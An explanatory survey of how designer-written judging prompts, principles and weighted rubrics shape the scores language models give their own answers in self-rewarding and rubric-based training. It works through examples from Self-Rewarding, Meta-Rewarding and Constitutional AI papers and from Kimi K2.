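# How much designer-written judging prompts and rubrics determine the scores a language model gives itself

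## How a model comes to score its own answers

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Developers also use language models to grade answers, giving the model a request, an answer and grading instructions, and asking for a score or a verdict. A model used this way is called a judge. The judging prompt is the full set of instructions the judge receives, covering the qualities to look for, the scale, the order of the parts and the format of the reply. Each stated quality is a criterion, and a rubric is a written set of criteria, often with weights or a description of each score level.

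Language models first served as judges when people wanted a cheap substitute for human raters in comparing finished systems. In some training methods, a model now writes several answers, judges them itself and learns from its own verdicts. People no longer mark the individual answers, but they write the marking instructions, such as a scale with one point per criterion, a list of principles or a weighted rubric. These instructions presumably shape what the model learns to value, but how far they do so is hard to test because they are only one of several causes of a score.

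In pointwise scoring, a judge is given one answer at a time and returns a number, or a yes or no for each criterion. In pairwise comparison, it is given two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also lists a listwise form, which covers several answers at once. Scoring four answers pointwise takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six. But pointwise scores depend on how the judge uses the scale, and many answers tie on a short scale. Pairwise comparison avoids the scale, but judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

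### From scores to training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four answers to each request, then scored them under an additive prompt, which awards one point for each of five criteria met. Because the scores varied from run to run, the researchers had the model score every answer three times and averaged the results. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became the preferred and rejected answers in a preference pair. If the two averages were equal, the researchers discarded the pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs, and the model trained on them produced 6,942 more.

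Training on the pairs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way of learning from preferences without reinforcement learning. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimises

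−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The quantity falls as the model raises the probability of w relative to l, with each probability measured against the frozen copy's.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where the formula comes from. The goal is to find the model that earns the highest reward r while staying close to the frozen copy. For that model, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels that term, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, and training needs no separate model to predict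 it.

The formula doesn't include the judge's score, so a pair with average scores of 4.67 and 1.00 counts as much as a pair with 3.33 and 3.00. A new judging prompt that raised every score by one point would produce the same preference pairs, as long as no answer reached the top of the scale.

In reinforcement learning, the score is used in training as a reward, which makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored high. In the simplest version, a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a separate judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and the researchers rescale the score to between 0 and 1. With a rubric, the reward is usually a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calculates by multiplying each criterion's score by its weight and adding the results.

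Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, let the model in training supply those criterion scores itself. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, each with its own rubric. The model wrote four answers to a request and decided whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric, which had about eleven criteria on average. The reward was the points earned divided by the total positive points available, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The training procedure then subtracted the mean of the four rewards from each one and divided the result by their standard deviation. A judge that is too generous to all four answers by the same amount therefore does no harm here either, unless the limits on the reward come into play. However, the gaps between the answers' rewards affect training in a way that they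 do not under DPO.

Even if a study shows that a new prompt moved the average score by half a point, training on those scores could come out the same, because training uses only the order of the answers to each request and, in reinforcement learning, the gaps between their scores.

### Five things that can fix a score

A self-assigned score is the score a model gives its own answer. It can depend on five things: the answer, the judging prompt, the judge's weights, the human-labelled examples used to train the judge, and the procedure that turns the judge's output into a number.

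A score should reflect the answer being judged, but the answer often accounts for less of the score than one would hope. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions fifty times each. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the paper attributes the other 44.7% to chance variation between runs. The split depends on the answers as well as the judges, since the same amount of noise would be a smaller share of the variance if the answers were very uneven in quality.

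*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge J with a rubric r as an evaluator M(p, x) = J(p, x; r), which scores answer x to request p. Changing r changes the evaluator, even though the model stays the same. In the paper's example, a rubric asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. This is vague enough that a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30. Designers also differ over what a word should mean. Chehbouni and colleagues found three studies that had judges rate the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark. One study gave its own definition of fluency, one gave none, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

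A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold what the judge has learned about good answers. In the same formula, keeping r and replacing J also changes the evaluator. In self-rewarding training this happens without anyone choosing it, because each round changes the weights, so the same prompt goes to a slightly different judge.

Human-labelled examples affect scores through the model's weights, and they carry human preferences that a reader of the prompt cannot see. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on 1,630 worked examples of judging before it scored any answers for the self-rewarding rounds. A model had written the examples, and the researchers kept only those in which its scores ranked the answers as human raters had. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge's scores put two answers in the same order as human rankings do, rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after this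 training, with the judging prompt unchanged.

The scoring procedure includes how the judge generates its output and how repeated scores are combined. A judge normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran judges five times on identical prompts. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues also scored at 0.7, with other models and tasks, and relied on averaging to reduce the noise.

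Averaging three whole-number scores gives a multiple of one third, so two answers that would tie at 4 in a single run may end up at 4 and 3.67. The rule against ties no longer excludes them, and they become a preference pair even though the difference may be due to chance. Scores can also be lost at the parsing step, where a program extracts the number from the judge's reply. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), a study of judges across 27 languages, left out every reply that contained no valid score from 1 to 5.

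### Three tests

Researchers can reword the judging prompt without changing its meaning, change what the prompt asks for, or keep the prompt and change the judge. These tests measure different things, and much confusion comes from treating the result of one as the result of another.

Wording sensitivity is how much a judge's verdicts change when the prompt's phrasing, order or numbering changes but its meaning does not. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures it by comparing verdicts from prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Some verdicts would differ even without rewording, so the baseline is repeat agreement, or how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt is run twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each item four times, twice in each wording, and subtracted repeat agreement from agreement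 across wordings. If a judge's verdicts match on 96% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 88% when it is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by 8 points, and the other 4 points of disagreement are noise. The subtraction is misleading for a very noisy judge, because its agreement is already too low for rewording to reduce it much further, and the researchers do not interpret cases with repeat agreement below 0.90.

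The test also assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to share the task or rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. By that standard, a prompt that asks for a score out of ten is not a rewording of one that asks for a score out of five.

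Changing what the judging prompt asks for measures content sensitivity. The verdict should change, often in a predictable direction. A judge that rewarded short answers under one prompt should score them lower under a prompt that asks for full detail.

The same rubrics can produce very different scores when a different model applies them. Ye and colleagues had three models use the same rubrics to grade Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the hardest HealthBench questions. Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288. Kimi-K2, another Chinese model, gave it 0.250, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147. Replacing a model that has been scoring itself changes the weights used for grading and also removes any self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to errors by weaker graders, which they find tend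 to raise scores. Self-preference may have contributed, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because Kimi-K2 was grading another model's answers and still gave them a much higher score than GPT-4.1 did.

Gaps of this kind are unlikely to be due to chance. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as they did over ten runs of one judge, depending on the quality being tested.

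### What it means when a score moves

Suppose that rewording a judging prompt without changing its criteria changes the score. A judge that applied only those criteria would have given the same score both times, so some other feature of the text changed the score, and the designer probably did not choose that feature for its effect. A large wording effect is therefore evidence that the text influences the score, but also evidence against the designer's control over it.

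A steady score also doesn't show that the criteria affect the judge's scoring. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would pass the rewording test perfectly. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which gives a perfect score to a judge that is wrong on every item, as long as it makes the same errors under both wordings.

One way to test whether a judge follows its criteria is to change them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of one criterion in each. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and larger ones may do better. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and reversing a criterion may not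 always reverse the correct verdict. If a criterion requires the correct dose and its reversal requires a wrong one, an answer that names no dose fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. Even so, the figures are low enough that the difference between giving a judge a criterion and the judge following it matters in practice. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest a possible reason, citing earlier research which found that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance.

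### One answer, two prompts, two judges

No single number can express how much the text of a judging prompt influences scores. Suppose two judges score the same answer, first under prompt P and then under prompt Q.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Judge B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

Switching the judging text from P to Q changes judge A's score by two points and doesn't change judge B's. The average change of one point describes neither judge, so we can't say how much the text determines the scores without specifying which judge reads it.

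A standard analysis of variance, which divides the spread of scores among its causes, attributes half of the variance here to the prompt and none to the judge, since both judges average 3. The other half goes to the interaction, the part that arises only from particular combinations of judge and prompt. The choice of judge therefore matters even though the judge alone explains 0% of the variance, because it determines whether the prompt has any effect.

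The table also doesn't show which judge is better. If Q only rephrases P, the score should stay the same, so judge B is better. If Q sets a stricter standard that the answer fails to meet, judge A is better, because its score changed as the designer intended and B's did not.

Mehrabi and colleagues found the same pattern in real judges. Among other changes, they translated the instructions and rubric from English into the language of the text under review, which was meant to change the wording but keep the meaning. On identical texts, the translation raised the mean score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the mean score from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. Mean scores from two Qwen models fell by 0.20 and 0.10. These changes largely cancel out, so the average across the four judges rose by only about 0.05. Over the whole study, which compared nine styles of prompt,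 the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the style of prompt for 1.2%, and the interaction between the two for 5.6%.

Three caveats apply to these figures. Most of the texts were good human-written references, so many scores were near the top of the scale and had little room to differ. Native speakers had checked only some of the translations. Gemma 3 also gave unusually low scores under the plain English prompt, with a mean of 2.29 on question answering, so part of the rise in its scores may be a return to a more typical level. Even with these caveats, the judges' scores moved in different directions.

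The model that wrote the answers may matter too. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how well other models use software tools, replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction. When Qwen3-32B judged answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this change lowered its agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a different judge and a different writer, the effect differed in size and, on hard tasks, in direction. Because both models changed at once, the comparison does not show which one was responsible for the difference. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges the answers, so the writer and the judge change together in every round.

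## Published prompts: the five-point scale of self-rewarding training

A published judging prompt is the most direct evidence of what its designers wanted a model to reward. Yuan and colleagues printed theirs in full, and other research groups have since copied it almost word for word. That short prompt has set the scoring standard in several lines of work on self-rewarding training.

### The five points

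The prompt tells the judge to review a user's question and a response with an "additive 5-point scoring system". A response can earn one point on each of five grounds:

1. It is relevant and gives some information on the question. It may be incomplete or contain irrelevant material.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question, "but does not completely resolve the query or provide a direct answer".
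3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way. It doesn't matter whether it reads like an AI assistant's work or like a blog or a search result.
4. It clearly takes an AI assistant's perspective, answers directly and comprehensively, and is well organised and helpful. Slight flaws in clarity, conciseness or focus are acceptable.
5. It fits the question perfectly, contains nothing superfluous, shows expert knowledge, and is engaging and insightful.

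The question and the response come next. The judge must then justify its total in up to 100 words and write the total after the word "Score". The prompt ends with a reminder to assess from an AI assistant's perspective, use knowledge from web search where necessary, and award the points systematically.

Yuan and colleagues call the five qualities relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but some of the criteria in the prompt are broader than these labels. The fourth point, labelled clarity, depends on voice, directness, completeness and organisation, and an answer can earn it despite small lapses in clarity. The fifth combines expert knowledge with brevity and an engaging style, so the judge has to decide whether an expert but dull answer earns it.

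None of the five points mentions accuracy. A judge may withhold points from a false answer because it is not useful or shows no expert knowledge, but the prompt does not tell it to. The scale also has no point for avoiding harm. Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work and suggest that a model could also judge its own answers for safety.

The prompt makes an AI assistant's voice a condition of the fourth point and mentions it again in the fifth point and the closing reminder. A judge who applied the text strictly would give an excellent answer in a human expert's voice no more than three points. The designers clearly set this value through their wording, and most users would not think of it first.

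### A complete answer and the second point

The second point is a bigger problem because it conflicts with the fourth. The prompt awards the second point to an answer that does not fully resolve the question, and the fourth to one that answers directly and comprehensively. No answer can meet both conditions, so the highest possible score under a literal reading is 4.

A stricter literal reading is also possible, because phrases such as "a third point" and "a fourth point" suggest that each point depends on the one before. A complete answer would then fail at the second step and score 1. A more generous reading gives the second point to an answer that covers a substantial part of the question *even if* it does not resolve it. The designers probably meant this, since the first and fourth points use "even if" to introduce flaws that the judge should overlook. A perfect answer therefore scores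 5, 4 or 1, depending on which reading the judge uses.

In practice, judges seem to read the second point generously rather than literally, which allows them to use the top of the scale. Yuan and colleagues' model did give some answers a 5, and they measured how often people also ranked those answers highest.

The odd wording traces back to a prompt by Xian Li and others, which Yuan and colleagues adapted. Li and colleagues had used it in a method called instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes requests to fit existing web documents and then grades the resulting pairs to select training data. Their prompt also has a five-point scale, but the judge picks just one of the levels. Level 2 is for an answer that covers most of what the user asked without addressing the question directly, for example by giving a general method instead of the exact solution.

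When a judge chooses one level from a list, the description of a 2 can sensibly include what is wrong with the answer. Yuan and colleagues turned the levels into points to be added up, because the additive version agreed better with human rankings in their early tests. The wording for the second point still describes the defect, so, taken literally, it requires an answer to have that defect to earn the point.

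The same history probably explains why the scale includes a criterion for an AI assistant's voice. Level 3 of the older prompt is for a complete and helpful answer that looks like an excerpt from a blog or web page, perhaps with personal opinions or a mention of the comments section. Someone filtering web documents needs such a rule. In self-rewarding training the model writes every answer itself, so few answers should look like web excerpts, and the criterion is less useful for telling them apart.

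The reference to web search also came from the older prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept it, though they note that their model could not search the web. A judge with no search tool might ignore the instruction or treat its own memory as a search result, and the prompt doesn't specify which it should do.

### One request through the loop

The loop starts with new requests, which Yuan and colleagues had a separate, fixed model write after seeing eight examples, six of them from human-written data. Each request gets four answers, and each answer gets three scores. Suppose a request asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Answers A and B resolve the question completely, while C and D cover only part of it. The scores in this example are invented.

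| Answer | Three scores | Average | Average if complete answers lose the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| B (complete) | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| C (partial) | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| D (partial) | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

On the ordinary averages, A has the highest score and D the lowest, so they form a pair for training, with A preferred and D rejected. B and C are not used, so the twelve judgments produce only one pair. After DPO training on thousands of such pairs, the new model answers new requests and judges its own answers with the same prompt.

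The last column shows the scores if the judge reads the ambiguous second point literally. A and B each lose a point in every run, and the partial answers keep theirs. A, the complete answer, then ties with C, a partial one, for the top score. D is still the rejected answer, but the preferred answer could be either A or C. A different reading could therefore affect training even if no one edited the prompt.

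The loop also uses less information than the prompt seems to provide. The judge writes a short justification, but it does not have to list which points it awarded, and only the total goes into the average. C received a 4 in its second run, and training uses that score the same way whether the judge rated C comprehensive this time or gave it the fifth point without the fourth.

The designers also chose the cap of five, and its effect depends on how many scores are averaged. Three whole-number scores between 0 and 5 can produce only 16 different averages, while eleven scores, the number a later group used, can produce 56. Adding runs therefore makes the scale finer without changing the prompt. However, more runs do not help once every answer reliably scores 5, because a better answer cannot score higher.

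### Later methods built on the same text

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers from Meta, Berkeley and New York University used the prompt in their own method. Their printed version keeps the five points and the reference to web search, and omits only the final sentence about awarding points systematically. Their model, based on Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer eleven times.

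They also gave the model a third job, as a "meta-judge" that compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and chose the more accurate one. The winning and losing judgments became preference pairs for training the model as a judge. The meta-judge's instructions repeat the five points as the standard for deciding which judgment is better, so the scale shapes the training data twice, first when the model scores answers and again when it selects the judgments that teach it how to score.

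The researchers did not rely on the text for everything. Its fifth point asks for answers without extraneous information, yet they found that the judge still tended to favour long ones, and they dealt with this outside the prompt. They treated all answers close to the top score as equally good and took the shortest of them as the preferred answer. From those close to the bottom they took the longest as the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets how close is close enough. An answer counts as near the top if its score is at least

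highest − ρ · (highest − lowest)

In the final round, ρ was 0.4. With the ordinary averages from the carpet example, the threshold is 4.33 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.53, which both A and B pass. If B is shorter, the model learns to prefer B, even though it scored A higher. In this case, the designers' threshold formula controlled the outcome more than a sentence in the judging prompt did.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the text for both their own method and the ordinary self-rewarding baseline. They kept the closing reminder in full and added a general instruction at the start, telling the model to be a "helpful and precise evaluator" and to give objective, constructive feedback.

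The researchers were concerned that the preferred and rejected answers become too alike as a model improves, which weakens the training signal. They therefore drew some rejected answers from the original model and some preferred answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead. The current model still scored all of these candidates using the five points, so the new method changed which answers were scored but not the scoring standard. To show that the problem existed, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers with the same prompt, and found that the gap between them shrank ninefold over the rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. Using another judge removes one source of bias, but both the diagnosis and the training could miss any quality that the five points leave out, such as accuracy.

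### The same text as a baseline

Other researchers have used the prompt mainly as something to improve on. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced written judging with a reward calculated from a model's own probabilities after DPO training, so their method, DICE, needs no judging prompt. Their baseline uses the five points with a new ending that asks for brief step-by-step justifications and a score from 0 to 5. It leaves out the reminders about the AI assistant's perspective and web search.

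Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompted baseline did less well with their stronger model because scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good answers. Their results don't isolate that cause, because DICE also penalised long answers and mixed in older preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, DICE reached a length-adjusted win rate of 19.0% after one round with the model Zephyr 7B, against 15.4% for the baseline. Without the length penalty, DICE's win rate was 15.9%. Without either addition it was 13.3%, below the baseline, so replacing the written standard was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

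Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also kept the prompt for their baseline, removing only the reference to web search. In their own method, the model compares pairs of responses using two other published prompts. The AlpacaEval prompt asks which output is best "from a human perspective". The prompt from Chatbot Arena, a site that compares chatbots, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Together, the two prompts add accuracy to the written criteria and drop the AI assistant's voice. The researchers showed each pair in both orders under both prompts and averaged the four results.

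Zhou and colleagues had a reason to distrust the original arrangement. After training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the five-point prompt, they compared its written verdicts with the preferences implied by its probabilities. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance, even for pairs the model had just trained on. Zhou and colleagues think that the earlier verdicts may have been wrong, or that the model may not have improved as a judge. Either way, a score given under the prompt was a poor guide to what the model had come to prefer when writing.

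Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, also used the prompt as a baseline for grading solutions to mathematical problems, a task it was not designed for. In their version, the total score is placed in a box so that a program can find it. Their own method uses no judging prompt. Its score is the average probability that the model gives to the words or symbols of its final answer.

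RewardMATH, one of the tests Du and colleagues used, gives the judge ten solutions to a problem, of which one is correct. Random choice would pick the correct one 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B picked it 13.3% of the time with the five-point prompt and 27.1% of the time with the confidence score. The researchers observed that the prompted judge tended to give high scores and that scoring in whole numbers left many solutions tied.

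The model's limited ability to check mathematics seems to have mattered more than the criteria in the prompt. The five-point prompt had no accuracy criterion, and a wrong solution can be relevant, comprehensive and well organised. But when the researchers told the same model to check each solution step by step and say whether it was correct, using the probability of a "yes" as the score, the success rate rose only to 16.6%, and some of that gain may have come from avoiding ties.

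### The standard and the judge

All five of these later papers can be traced to the same author-written standard, which they either base their method on or use as a comparison. The printed prompts are good evidence of who chose the criteria, but they cannot show whether a judge applied them. The experiments in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* give a reason to doubt that judges do.

The judging prompt tells the model to add up single points, which should give whole numbers, but after training with the meta-judging method the model began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9. The researchers saw some benefit in this because finer scores separate good answers better. The mean score for answers written by the original Llama 3 model also rose, from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of training. The judging prompt was the same throughout, so the rise came from changes in the judge.

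The meta-judge's prompt included the five-point scale and an instruction to pick the more accurate judgment, but the meta-judge favored judgments with higher scores. When the two scores differed, it chose the higher one in 63% of comparisons at first and in almost 98% after one round of training.

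## Published principles and rubrics: who chose the criteria and weights

The five-point prompt gives every criterion the same weight, and one group of researchers chose both the wording and the points. Other published methods divide these choices. A company's staff may write the criteria while a model sets the weights, or people may write both and leave the judge to combine them. Identifying who decided what earns a high score therefore requires checking who chose the criteria, the weights and the rule that combines them.

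### One principle for each comparison

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label the harm. They wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and had a judge use it to pick the better of two answers.

A model already trained on revised, less harmful replies writes two answers to a request meant to draw out harmful ones. A program then picks one of 16 principles at random and builds a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One of the principles begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

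The researchers rescale the probabilities the judge gives to options A and B so that they add up to 1, and use the results as labels instead of a written verdict. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.12 and B 0.04, the label for A is 0.12 / 0.16, or 0.75. A separate preference model learns to predict these labels, and its scores become the reward in reinforcement learning.

In the main version, a language model trained only to predict text judged answers that a different model had written. The labels are therefore not strictly self-assigned scores, but the principles guide the judge as a judging prompt does in self-rewarding training.

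Each pair gets only one principle, so no label is an average over the whole constitution. The averaging happens when the preference model learns from many pairs. Write pₖ for the probability that the judge would give to answer A under principle k. The preference model never sees which principle the program drew, so the best it can do for pairs of a given kind is to predict the average,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16

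Suppose a user asks how to open a locked shed. Answer A explains how, and answer B politely declines. A principle about illegal activity might lead the judge to give A a probability of 0.3, while a principle about thoughtful and respectful replies might lead it to give 0.7. The label depends on which principle is drawn. Over many similar pairs, a preference model trained on just those two principles would learn to give answers like A a probability near 0.5.

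The researchers generated 182,831 comparisons, so they used each principle to judge about 11,400 of them. They observed qualitatively that mixing the principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout.

### Weights by repetition

The constitution has no written weights, but qualities that appear in more principles get more weight. Twelve of the 16 principles mention harm in some form, and two mention honesty. If each principle is equally likely to be drawn, honesty comes up in one comparison in eight, always alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a seventeenth principle about honesty would raise its share to three in 17.

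Bai and colleagues wrote the principles themselves and say they chose them "in a fairly ad hoc manner for research purposes". One principle favours the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, and another favours the more family-friendly answer. Three discourage answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. The researchers added such wording to stop the judge from favouring overreactions, and thought the trained model behaved better as a result.

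None of the principles defines harm, so the judge must supply a definition. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their method as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model. They also begin the judging prompt with worked examples, each with its own principle and a pair of answers written in advance. These examples can influence how the judge interprets a principle, although they are not part of the constitution.

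In a variant of the method, the researchers had a model trained to be helpful reason in writing before it chose a reply, which produced probabilities close to 0 or 1. They limited these to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the model trained on the labels otherwise learned to give more extreme replies. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.99 both became 0.60, so the labels still recorded which reply the model preferred but little about how strongly it preferred it.

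The researchers also decided to keep relying on people to judge helpfulness. Human raters supplied 135,296 comparisons, about 43% of the preference model's data. The principles don't set this mix of data, which partly determines how the final model balances helpfulness against harmlessness.

Anthropic has since moved away from lists of standalone principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, written mostly as prose explaining the reasons for the values it sets out. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The old principles were short instructions for choosing between two answers, whereas a judge that ranks answers by the new document has to work out which passages apply and how to balance them.

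### The weighted sum

A weighted rubric states the balance in numbers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for turning a judge's verdicts into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for a desired quality and negative for a fault. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and g is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward is

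R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each desired quality it has and the absolute value of the weight of each fault it avoids. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

A rubric might award 5 points for meeting one criterion and 3 for meeting another, and deduct 2 for a fault. If answer X meets only the first criterion, answer Y meets only the second, and neither has the fault, X scores 5 and Y scores 3. If the designer then cuts the first weight from 5 to 2, X scores 2 and ranks below Y.

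| | First criterion | Second criterion (+3) | Fault (−2) | Reward, first weight 5 | Reward, first weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | met | not met | avoided | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70 | (2 + 2) / 7 = 0.57 |
| Answer Y | not met | met | avoided | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.50 | (3 + 2) / 7 = 0.71 |

The ranking flips even though the judge's verdicts are the same. X leads whenever the first weight is greater than 3, because the two answers differ only in which of the first two criteria they meet. A preference pair built from these rewards would train the model to prefer X under the original weights and Y under the new ones.

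The weights also determine how much a judge's mistake changes the reward. With the original weights, Y's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0 if the judge wrongly marks the first criterion as met, but falls only to 0.3 if the judge wrongly marks the fault as present. A designer who gives one criterion a very large weight therefore relies heavily on the judge to get that criterion right.

The exact form of the sum matters less than the weights. Let E be the points an answer earns after penalties, P the total of the positive weights, and N the total size of the negative ones. Ye and colleagues' reward is E / P, and Mahmoud and colleagues' formula is equivalent to (E + N) / (P + N). Both increase linearly with E, so they rank the answers to a request in the same order. Ye and colleagues' training also rescales each group of rewards, which removes any remaining difference.

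The exception comes from Ye and colleagues' rule that no reward may fall below 0. Under their formula, an answer that meets neither of the desired criteria gets 0 whether or not it commits the fault, because the rule turns −2/8 into 0. Under the other formula, the same answer gets 0.2 if it avoids the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The rule can therefore cancel a penalty that the designer wrote into the rubric.

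All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' data were positive, so their own experiments included no penalties. They used rubrics from RubricHub, which has separate criteria for each request, for nearly 36,000 medical and science requests. At that scale, the people who run the training are unlikely to have read every criterion or chosen every weight.

### When the judge does the weighing

Models often choose each criterion's importance as well as its wording. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with 7 to 20 criteria per request. The models labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9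 by avoiding the mistake.

With these weights, four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion. If a rubric had one essential fact and four optional points of style, a correct but bare answer would earn 1.0 of the 2.2 points available, or 0.45, while a wrong but polished answer would earn 1.2 points, or 0.55. The researchers had stated that factual correctness must outweigh style, but whether it does depends on how many criteria of each kind the drafting model writes. A wrong answer would be less likely to outscore a correct one if the rubric included several essential facts.

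The researchers call this sum explicit aggregation. They also tried an implicit version, in which the judge receives the whole rubric at once, with the labels but not the numbers, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The judge therefore determines how much more an essential criterion counts than an optional one.

This lets the judge handle cases that a sum gets wrong. It could give the polished but wrong answer a 2 because the error makes the rest worthless. A sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts can't do this, because each criterion adds the same amount regardless of the others. But the judge may also be misled by the polish and give the answer an 8, and the designer's text contains no weights to prevent this.

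An explicit sum also lets a designer check more than implicit weighting does. Three yes-or-no criteria allow only eight patterns of verdicts, and the weights set the reward for each pattern before the judge runs. If the researchers have kept the verdicts, they can calculate the effect of a new weight, as in the case of X and Y. With implicit weighting, they must rerun the judge after every change of label, and another judge may respond to the change differently.

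The implicit version trained the better model overall. The researchers found that fixed sums can be brittle but offer more control and are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to practitioners. They also tried giving every request the same list of general criteria with equal weights. People can read and check such a list in full, which is impractical with 20,000 separate rubrics, but it trained a weaker model because it missed what individual requests needed.

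### Kimi and its own rubrics

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2, which it released in 2025, partly by having the model judge its own answers against written rubrics. Kimi K2 wrote several answers to a request, then compared them in pairs using a combination of rubrics. Moonshot used this method for requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, and automatic checks for tasks like mathematics and programming.

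The judge worked from three sets of rubrics. The core set describes the general character that Moonshot wanted in its assistant, under three headings:

- Clarity and relevance. The answer should deal fully with what the user wants, without unnecessary detail or long lists. If the user needs a choice, it should give one clear choice.
- Conversational fluency. The answer should keep the conversation natural, offer useful observations, match its tone to the situation and ask follow-up questions sparingly.
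- Objectivity. The answer should stick to the substance of the request, without flattering the user or commenting on the way the request is put.

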